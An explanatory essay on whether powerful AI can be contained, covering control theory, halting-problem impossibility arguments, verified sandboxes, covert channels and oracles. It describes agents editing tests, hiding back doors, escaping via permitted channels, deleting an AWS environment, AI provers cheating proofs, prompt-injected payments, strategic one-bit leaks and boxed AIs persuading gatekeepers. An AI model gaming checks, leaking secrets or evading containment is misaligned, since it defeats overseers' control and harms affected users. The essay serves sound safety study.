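# Whether Powerful AI Can Be Contained, and What Containment Would Require

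## What it means to contain or control an AI system

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach, send out or change, whatever the system is disposed to do. AI control is broader and means people's ability to set a system's goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Much of the early debate about both concerned machines far more capable than any that existed. The subject has since become practical, because companies now give long pieces of work to AI systems that act with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. Researchers disagree about whether people could keep control of systems at least as capable as humans, partly because they use the same words for different things.

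A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them is enough to run the model elsewhere. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

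### Containment, control and alignment

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair its software. The agent runs in a sandbox with no internet connection, works on a copy of the code, and can hand over its repairs only as a file, which an engineer reads before anyone uses it. Suppose also that faulty training left the agent disposed to hide a back door in whatever it writes. The agent is well contained, but it is misaligned, because alignment is the match between what a system is disposed to do and what the people responsible for it intend. Customers are safe as long as the engineer catches the back doors.

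Now suppose the company trains a replacement that has no such tendency and does what the engineers mean. The engineers trust it, so they give it open internet access and the passwords to the live systems. This agent is aligned but not contained. All may go well if the training worked as thoroughly as the engineers believe and no outsider tricks the agent with instructions planted on a web page.

In both cases, control is a separate question from containment. The engineers only partly control the walled-in agent, because they can switch it off but cannot get honest code out of it. The well-disposed agent will stop when they ask, but they first have to notice that it is doing something they want stopped. Verma (2026) adds in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. An intact sandbox does not prove containment,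 because containment depends on the agent's permissions, the actions it is able and allowed to take. Bhushan (2026) writes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that in British government tests in 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without having to escape the sandbox.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, while strong enough safety measures might control a system that does not. That alignment is sufficient is close to true by definition, but it is hard to find out whether a given system is robustly aligned. Uuk and colleagues add that how strong the safety measures must be depends on how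 capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a very capable one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or that the system keeps them from securing what they need. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues apply the term as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could include a brief failure. They also report a scale that includes cases between these two definitions. A deviation does little harm and is easy to end. A bounded loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it. A strict loss of control does severe and lasting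 harm.

People can lose control of AI even if no system resists them. Loss of control is active when a system works around human oversight. It is passive when people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because they trust them or because competitors do the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

### Bostrom's two kinds of method

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods for controlling a superintelligent AI into two classes: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals beforehand so that it has no tendency to do harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives examples of each. Capability control includes boxing (physical or informational confinement) and stunting (running the AI on inferior hardware). Motivation selection includes direct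 specification, where designers program ethical principles into the system, and domesticity, where they train it to keep its activities within narrow bounds.

Bostrom's list of capability methods also includes tripwires and incentives. A tripwire is a monitor that looks for dangerous thoughts or actions. Incentive methods place the system in surroundings that reward good behaviour, for instance with cryptographic tokens. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates control over a system's options from control over its incentives. Taking away the internet connection removes an option, so the system could not carry out certain kinds of hacking even if it tried. Making sure that it would be caught leaves the option open but makes it unattractive, which works only if being caught would harm the system's objectives. Containment has to hold whatever the system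 is disposed to do, so boxing is the method on Bostrom's list that counts as containment, and incentives are only a means of control.

*Superintelligence Safety* (2019) examined Bostrom's list using requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must do. It judged existing practice probably adequate for capability control and found motivation selection much harder to specify. That seems right, since "no network connection" is a clearer instruction than "good intentions". But stating a requirement is much easier than enforcing it against a capable system.

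The distinction between capability control and motivational control is still in use, but some proposals combine the two. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an inner sandbox that designers deliberately make somewhat weak, so that any system nearing dangerous capability could break out, which would quickly lead to shutdown. The paper classifies this as partly capability control and partly motivational control.

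### Four conditions for being in control

Most writing on loss of control does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people are in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and lottery winners do not control winning, because no honest method wins reliably.

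They then name four conditions that whoever is in control must meet. Their examples are mostly thermostats and delivery companies, but the conditions also apply well to a laboratory supervising an agent.

The laboratory must be able to set goals and to reset them. For example, it might ask an agent to speed up a database, learn halfway through that the change would break a customer's system, and need to call off the work. Resetting fails if the agent keeps following its old instructions. This is a failure of corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Resetting can also fail because a company has spent so much on a system built for one purpose that it will not pay to change it. A laboratory can also lose the authority to set goals by accident. Chin and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted and rewrote an entire environment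 at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, with an outage of more than 13 hours. On their reading, the company had inadvertently given the agent the power to reset some of its goals.

The next requirement is a working control loop, in which the laboratory repeatedly senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes. For example, it might log every command the agent runs, have an engineer or a monitoring program decide whether a command looks wrong, and cut the agent's network access if it does. Any of these steps can fail. The logs may record commands but not the reasons for them, the engineer may face too many alerts to sort through, or the cut may come after the data has left. Decisions can also fail when the sensors work. Chin and colleagues recall the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, whose system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact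 but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. As well as good sensors, the person or program making the decisions needs a good enough model of what is being decided about, and such a model is hard to get for an AI agent.

#### Requisite variety

A laboratory can have a sound feedback loop and still lack the means to deal with the problems it detects. The relevant principle is the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Variety is the number of different states or responses available. In the law's simplest form, a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances.

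Suppose an agent can go wrong in twelve ways, the laboratory has three possible responses, and only one result is acceptable. Suppose also that, under any one response, different faults lead to different results. Each response can then produce the acceptable result for at most one fault, so the laboratory can deal with at most three of the twelve. Whichever responses it chooses, the twelve faults will lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. To get the acceptable result every time, the laboratory would need twelve responses.

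The second supposition matters a good deal because shutting the agent down turns many different faults into the same result, a stopped agent. An off switch is therefore much more useful than counting it as one response suggests. If the laboratory only wants to prevent harm, shutdown may be a sufficient response to nearly every fault, provided it comes in time. But a stopped agent does no work, so a laboratory that also wants the work done needs responses precise enough to correct a fault and let the agent continue.

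Chin and colleagues distinguish a controller's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. They give the example of a heater that could warm the room in a blizzard but has a setting, perhaps to save fuel, that never lets it run at full power. Another example is the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours and had to rely on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. A laboratory has the same problem if only one manager may order a halt and that manager is asleep.

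Containment is also harder because agents work fast and run in many copies. A fast agent may have time to act between checks. A review process that copes with one agent may fail with a large group, just as a missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. A more capable agent can also go wrong in more ways, including some its supervisors have not thought of. Carlsmith similarly argues that any strategy that relies on controlling options and incentives needs security, monitoring and enforcement that scale with the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

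#### Aligned subsystems

Finally, the parts of the controlling organisation must not work against the whole. Chin and colleagues, who use "alignment" more broadly than most AI researchers do, call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, whether the goals belong to machines, employees or departments. If a delivery company pays its drivers for each barcode they scan at an address, they may scan the code and keep the parcel. Similarly, an agent that a laboratory rewards for passing tests may edit the tests. The monitoring program and a product team with a release deadline are also parts of the organisation, so their goals must be aligned with it too.

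This condition need not contradict the view that people can control a misaligned system, because Chin and colleagues require only sufficient alignment, and only at the points where the goals meet. A driver's ambition to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the company if it stays outside working hours. Containment can be understood as a way to reduce the number of points where the goals meet, though it cannot remove the one where the agent hands over its work. For example, an agent with no network connection may have many bad tendencies that never affect anything the laboratory cares about.

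Each rule that keeps a subsystem aligned also removes some of its possible responses. An agent or engineer bound by too many rules may therefore be unable to handle an unforeseen fault.

### How much control, and whose

No one meets the four conditions completely. Goals can always fail, loops have faults, no controller has a response to every disturbance, and anyone who delegates work gives up some power over how it gets done. Control therefore comes in degrees, and it can fail at one level while holding at another. The iceberg opened five of the *Titanic*'s compartments, but the ship might well have stayed afloat with four flooded, each a local loss of control. Similarly, a laboratory may lose track of what an agent did in one session and still be able to delete the agent, restore its files and start again.

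Control also always belongs to somebody, so saying that humans are in control is incomplete unless we specify which humans, and of what. A driver who steals a company's truck takes control of it from the company. With AI, the split is often between developer and user. A system that closely follows its developer's intentions may refuse a user's request, and Uuk and colleagues note that the user then has less control because the developer has more.

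Chin and colleagues define loss of control more broadly than most. They want people to keep the ability to get what they need, such as a reliable food supply, and they allow that people might keep it without commanding AI systems directly. They also think people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. If anything that frustrates a goal is some loss of control, then the phrase also covers broken thermostats and misleading opinion polls, and they accept that loss of control in their sense is nothing new. The narrower question of whether a developer can predict, steer and stop an agent is more useful for testing that agent. The broad definition is useful when harm builds up across a society even though each AI system in it can still be switched off.

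### A ratchet

The spread of AI capability is hard to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy, and Casper and colleagues describe the risks from such models as spreading across borders irreversibly. They estimate that the best published models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading private ones, depending on the ability in question, so anyone with enough computers may fairly soon be able to do what only one company can do this year. A company can still delete a model that it alone holds, but its competitors will probably still know that such a model is possible.

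AI development can be called a controllable ratchet if it proceeds in steps that are hard to undo and people take each step only after showing that they can control AI at the level already reached. Control here means deciding when to take the next step, because earlier steps mostly can't be reversed. Before each step, a laboratory would have to show that it can redirect and stop its current agent, see what the agent is doing, respond to the faults the agent can cause, and rely on its own staff and monitors. This evidence would concern only the current agent, and how far it applies to a more capable one is a separate question.

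## Whether mathematics rules containment out

A mathematical proof that an agent will do no harm would be the most convincing evidence that a laboratory can control it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, published in a journal in 2021, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors argue that no general method could supply such proofs for a superintelligence. Their theorem is correct, but it is much narrower than the claim in the title of the Max Planck Society's press release about it, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

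### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there can be no halting checker, a procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in finite time, whether the program will stop.

The proof assumes that a halting checker exists and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use the checker to write a program called Contrary, which takes a program's text as input and checks whether that program would halt if given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary halts. So when Contrary runs on its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer. The checker is wrong in either case, so no halting checker is always right.

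It is still possible to tell whether some programs halt. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by waiting until it does, but if it is still running, no amount of waiting shows that it will never stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which anyone can check.

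*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the short standard proof. Take a program Q that has the property, and suppose that a program which runs forever without output lacks it. For any program P and input, build a combined program that first runs P on that input and then, if P ever finishes, behaves exactly like Q. The combined program has the property if P halts and lacks it if P does not. A checker for the property would therefore also be a halting checker, which is impossible. (If the endless program has the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.)

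### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a machine that runs a program R on an input D, where D is the state of the world. Their argument has four premises:

1. Containing the machine means having a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise.
2. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, a procedure that decides for any R and D whether running R on D would harm humans. The checker must do no harm itself, so it has to work out the consequences in isolation.
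3. A superintelligence is complex enough to simulate any program whatever, on any input.
4. Its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.

They then describe a program that amounts to two lines:

```
run program T on input I
harm humans
```

The first line can do no harm, because T runs cut off from the outside world. The second line does harm, but the machine reaches it only if T finishes. The whole program is therefore harmful exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could find out whether any given program halts by putting it in the first line and checking the result for harm. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker is impossible and, by the first two premises, so is containment.

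The argument's weak point is its first premise. Limiting what a system can reach does not require predicting what it will do. A sandbox without a network connection blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires that every harmless action be allowed. Their own proof relies on isolation, since T is harmless only because it is cut off. They rule out only a perfect filter, which stops everything harmful and lets through everything else.

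The published version comes close to admitting this. The 2016 preprint calls "such containment" impossible, while the 2021 abstract says "total containment" instead. Most engineers would be satisfied with the best case described in the 2021 text, in which people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

Catching unsafe programs can also be easier than certifying safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, running the program will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can certify every safe program. For example, a short program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation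 if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. For rules about secrecy, or about always answering eventually, no procedure can catch every violation either.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Soon after the journal version appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts the theorem but points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable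 in principle.

The third premise is meant to answer this reply, because predicting a superintelligence that can run any program as a subroutine is as hard as predicting every program. CSER responds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that useful work doesn't require them. It concedes that a system may be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

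The point about particular programs holds up well, but the proposal to do without arbitrary subroutines suits current agents poorly, because they routinely write and run code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked in parallel, each changing files, running commands and merging its work with the others'. An agent with a general command line can run any program it can write. A company could remove the command line, but it would lose much of what it bought the agent for.

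A laboratory could instead check each program before the agent runs it. Each is a particular program, and most should be easy. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test run of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a test run of 128 steps missed none at any length. (These figures leave out programs whose status could not be settled, and random instructions are only a rough guide to what agents write.)

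But a misaligned agent might make the deliberate effort CSER describes. Pérez-Acle also built programs designed to defeat a given checker. Each runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The programs are only a few hundred characters long and fooled every checker that didn't simulate the whole run. So CSER's reply is strong for code written in good faith but much weaker for code written to get past the checker. Against such code, a laboratory has to give up on getting a verdict for every program.

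### Settling for less than a perfect filter

One way around the theorem is to use a conservative checker, which returns only "safe" or "not shown safe". Linux has one for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core, and it admits only those it can prove safe. Even a crude checker that rejects any program containing the forbidden operation would reject the two-line program above without having to determine whether T halts.

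The checker also refuses safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that every checker of this kind, if it never admits an unsafe program, refuses infinitely many safe ones, including one about as long as the checker. On toy machines, the crude checker admitted 71.9% of the safe programs when the machines had three internal states, but only 47.3% when they had five. The share admitted by a similar test for secrecy fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A more sophisticated checker would do better, since exact answers are possible for machines this small.

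These percentages probably overstate the loss. A laboratory needs its checker to accept at least one adequate program for each job, not every safe program. If the checker rejects a program, the agent can write a simpler one or attach a proof of safety that the checker can verify. The loss will be greatest for open-ended work, where nobody can say in advance which operations the agent will need.

Another way around the problem is to limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, a checker can always reach an answer by running the program in isolation for T steps. The laboratory must then give up any job that takes longer. Pérez-Acle also proves that on some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running them to the limit, so checking them in advance saves little effort. And a trial run is conclusive only if the real run gets the same input, which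 can't be guaranteed for a program that reads live web pages.

A limit on memory also makes the question answerable in principle, since a program with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. But checking can take too long to be practical. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer stepping through a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

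A laboratory can also block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, without predicting whether the program will. This is ordinary containment, and the halting problem does not prevent it. But it requires a list of forbidden operations and enforcement software that works.

### Who has to prove what

Even if the halting problem doesn't show that containment is impossible, containment may still be impossible. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but according to Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that people could control highly capable AI in general, whether by containment or by other means. Yampolskiy concludes that they can't. He argues that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less than 100% is not enough when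 humanity's survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, so the claim is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Yampolskiy also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky distinguishes proving something impossible from stated axioms from saying "I can't see any way to do that". The halting argument is a proof of impossibility, but it rules out only the perfect filter. Whether people could direct a system more intelligent than they are is a separate question that does not depend on computability.

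Demanding 100% safety would rule out everyday activities too. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't lead to nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. The demand is more reasonable when a failure would be irreversible and the risk recurs. If each task carried a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million independent tasks would be about 63%. A tiny error rate may therefore be far too high for a system that runs continuously in many copies.

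Anyone who claims that containment can never work must prove it, and the halting problem doesn't supply that proof. A developer that wants to run a system whose failure nobody could undo needs evidence that its safeguards work for that system. Finding a gap in an impossibility proof doesn't provide that evidence, but the developer also doesn't need a general proof that AI is controllable, which is what Yampolskiy finds missing.

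In practice, the two camps recommend similar things. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider takes the theorem as proof that complete containment is impossible, then advises developers to accept a small error rate and focus on monitoring and human oversight. Someone who thought the theorem irrelevant could give the same advice.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs, and a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input. That is a fair objection to verifying the superintelligence itself, but it doesn't apply to the software around it, which can be small and simple.

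The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program may use) with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proofs show that the code meets its specification, that a component can change only what it has authority to change, and that it can learn only what it has permission to read. Alhindi (2026) points out in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* that these limits hold however capable the model inside a component becomes. The proofs assume that the hardware works and the machine starts up correctly, and they don't cover timing, which can serve as a covert channel (a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it).

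*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the same approach to the software that turns a model's output into actions. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works or which actions it returns, and shows that the software blocks every action that breaks a given policy. In the demonstration, the agent had four kinds of action, and the policy let it read files only in one folder, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. The guarantee fails if the agent can act without going through this software. It also provides almost no protection if one of the permitted actions is to run any command, because the policy then doesn't restrict what the command does.

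No comparable proof exists that a trained model is harmless, and the main obstacle is specifying harmlessness. Someone can state exactly which files an agent may open, but to specify harmlessness they would have to define harm for everything the model might write and everything people might do with it. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a single operation that harms humans. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related terms before proposing another. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation out of their proof.

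An experiment by Alhindi shows how much this matters. Alhindi ran agents on seL4 and tested them with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. When the kernel limited each agent to the functions its task required, successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Every attack that still succeeded used only permitted functions. About half of them used the payment function that the agent held for paying a bill, and sent the money to the attacker instead. The kernel can enforce whether an agent may make payments, but it has no way to tell whether a payment is right. (The prototype was also not a configuration that the seL4 proofs cover, so it tested the design and not a verified system.)

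### Whether proof has become practical

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI has since cut the cost by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, according to *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents both wrote and verified. The Claude Code agents mentioned above produced 1.6 million lines of proof development in 102 days while verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that an AI-assisted system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

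Verified isolation is also in commercial use. Amazon Web Services now runs a verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to keep customers' virtual machines apart on its newest Arm-based servers. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume that the compiler and hardware are correct. The verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had finished the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, which completes the proof of seL4's isolation on those processors under its stated assumptions.

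A laboratory can now reasonably aim for machine-checked proofs of the most critical parts of its isolation software, which would have been impractical for most laboratories a few years ago. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, predicts that AI will make verification practical for many more components, but not that verification will remove every risk.

When proofs take little effort to produce, mistakes are most likely to be in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes defects that proof did not catch, including an encoder that was correct for only one choice of settings. If AI agents write the proofs, they may also cheat. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists ways to do this, including weakening a specification until it is trivial and inserting commands that make the proof checker accept a step without proof. Moon and Varshney saw a milder version.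 When their AI system could read the code it was specifying, it sometimes left a field empty, so a safety property about that field was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof succeeded, and the specification passed all three of their quality checks.

People therefore still have to read the specification, but they can mostly leave the proof to the machine. In the xv6 project, most of the intermediate specifications needed little trust, because an error that made two parts of the kernel conflict would make the proof of the main theorem fail. The engineers still had to get the statement of that theorem and the assumptions behind it right themselves.

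## Whether a system can be isolated and still be useful

If a laboratory had a perfect sandbox, it could run any agent safely by giving it no way to send anything out, but the agent would then be useless. A useful agent has to deliver something, such as a repair, an answer or a proof, and any channel that carries this output can carry other things too. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes agents at OpenAI that turned their only permitted network connection into both a way out and a shared message board. A laboratory therefore has to decide how far it can restrict the channel before the system stops being useful, and then ask how much harm the agent could still do through it.

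### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The customer has to give the program private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Leaks are harder to detect than poor performance, which produces wrong results, because a leak usually leaves no evidence.

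An operating system can easily stop the program from saving the data in a file that its owner can open, or from storing it until the owner next calls. Leaks through the bill are harder to block because the owner has to receive a copy. If an honest price is about $100 and the program can choose the cents, there are 100 possible endings, so each bill can carry log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is enough to pass on the customer's age. If the customer insists on one of four fixed prices, the bill can carry only two bits. To reduce that to zero, the customer has to work out the bill from a published price list, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way.

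Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things not meant to carry any information, such as the load a program puts on the computer, which another program can notice. Later writers often include the bill, since it wasn't meant to carry the customer's data. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but any nonzero effect can be enough to get a message through.

A rule that the program never calls any other program would guarantee confinement, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system would break it. The alternative is to find and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much it can carry and accepting some leakage.

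### When one bit is enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that when a program can choose what to leak, shrinking the channel so that less leaks does not necessarily reduce the harm.

Suppose an agent works on a patient's 1,000-bit record, and engineers have narrowed the remaining channel until it passes only one bit. A faulty program might leak any bit, perhaps part of a postcode, which is 0.1% of the record and almost worthless. But an agent that chooses the bit to do damage can reveal whether the patient has an illness that would get them fired. That leak is also 0.1% of the record, but it does most of the harm that leaking the whole record could have done.

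Someone outside has to know which question the bit answers. The sender and receiver could agree on the question beforehand, but they may not need to. Two people who lose each other in a railway station may both head for the main clock without having agreed to, and game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. If the sender and receiver know enough of the same things, the most damaging question may be obvious to both, and the channel then has to carry only the answer.

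Even one bit per patient can be more than the sender needs. The entropy of a question is the average number of bits it takes to convey the answer. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, that is one bit. If only one patient in a hundred has the illness, it is

−0.01 log<sub>2</sub> 0.01 − 0.99 log<sub>2</sub> 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

With efficient coding, about 81 bits would therefore be enough to identify every affected patient among 1,000. The records total a million bits, so the engineers could truthfully report that more than 99.99% of the data had stayed inside.

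Narrowing the channel works much better when a thief needs most of the secret to do harm. Stealing a model, for example, requires nearly all of its weights. If the weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, sending them through a channel of 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. The patients' illnesses would leak through the same channel in under a tenth of a second.

### Which condition a boxed AI could meet

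According to Schroeder de Witt, an argument from little leakage to little harm needs at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, so it will not pick out the most damaging thing to send.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on a harmful question.
- The channel can carry less than the entropy of the most harmful question available to them.

It would be hard to show that a capable agent is not strategic, since companies buy agents partly for their ability to plan ahead and anticipate how others will react. Nobody can completely specify what a trained model will do, so nobody can certify that it lacks this ability. A laboratory might instead trust the agent not to use the ability for harm, but it would then be relying on alignment rather than containment.

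Whether the parties share enough knowledge to use hidden messages depends on who receives the output. If it goes only to a few engineers with no wish to conspire, there is nobody to read a hidden message. But another copy of the same model would share everything the first learned in training. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions, and preliminary work suggesting that this depends on shared files, repeated contact and common knowledge. A laboratory could therefore make coordination harder by wiping an agent's memory between tasks, which Lampson also required of a confined program, and by keeping copies from reading each other's work. The second measure is hard to reconcile with the growing practice of using AI to oversee AI.

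The condition on capacity looks most promising for routine work, because the laboratory can withhold secrets the agent doesn't need, even though it can't reduce a useful output below a fraction of a bit. An agent that schedules appointments can work without seeing diagnoses, and if it never receives them, it cannot leak them. An agent that recommends treatment needs the diagnoses, so the laboratory has to accept the risk of a leak or give up the work.

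All three conditions concern secrets that reach an outsider. A boxed AI could also harm the intended recipients of its output by giving them bad code or bad advice. Lampson set this problem aside because it seemed to have no general technical solution short of certifying the program.

### Oracles

An answer to a question is about as narrow as a useful output can get. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles, AIs that act in the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with these, because people read the answers and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is perfect and that the oracle aims to escape. The oracle might still pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or give answers whose later effects lead to its release.

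An oracle could influence the world through its forecasts without lying. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, investors respond to an oracle's predictions about companies. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have earned 6, a prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 leads to a profit of exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5). An oracle rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do best to predict 10.5, which would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5.

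Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps it, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o),

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it earns a reward only when it has none. In the simulation it learned to predict unread cases perfectly. Its predictions were still wrong whenever people did read them, because it was forecasting a world in which nobody had heard the forecast.

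The design only suits questions whose answers a machine can mark later without human help. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where the oracle's answer goes unread. The design also assumes that the oracle pursues only this reward and cannot tamper with the marking. The design is therefore only an incentive, and would not contain a system with other goals.

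A low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, comes closer to containment. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. But twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of about a million messages, so a series of harmless answers might add up to a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's objective cover only its next answer. They also warn that two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer might collude if people can't check and reward the first before running the second.

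A safe answer here means one that will not lead to the oracle's release, but a short answer can do plenty of harm without that. If engineers ask whether a reactor is ready to restart, a false "yes" takes only one bit and could cause an accident. As with the patient's record, the size of the message is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on what people do with it. Low-bandwidth oracles are best suited to questions where a wrong answer does little harm or is easy to catch.

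### The person who reads the answers

The best-known argument that a human gatekeeper would fail comes from a series of role-plays. In 2002, Yudkowsky twice played a boxed AI in a private text chat of at least two hours. Each opponent had said that nothing could persuade them to release the AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay $10 in one game and $20 in the other if the gatekeeper held out, but both let the AI out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

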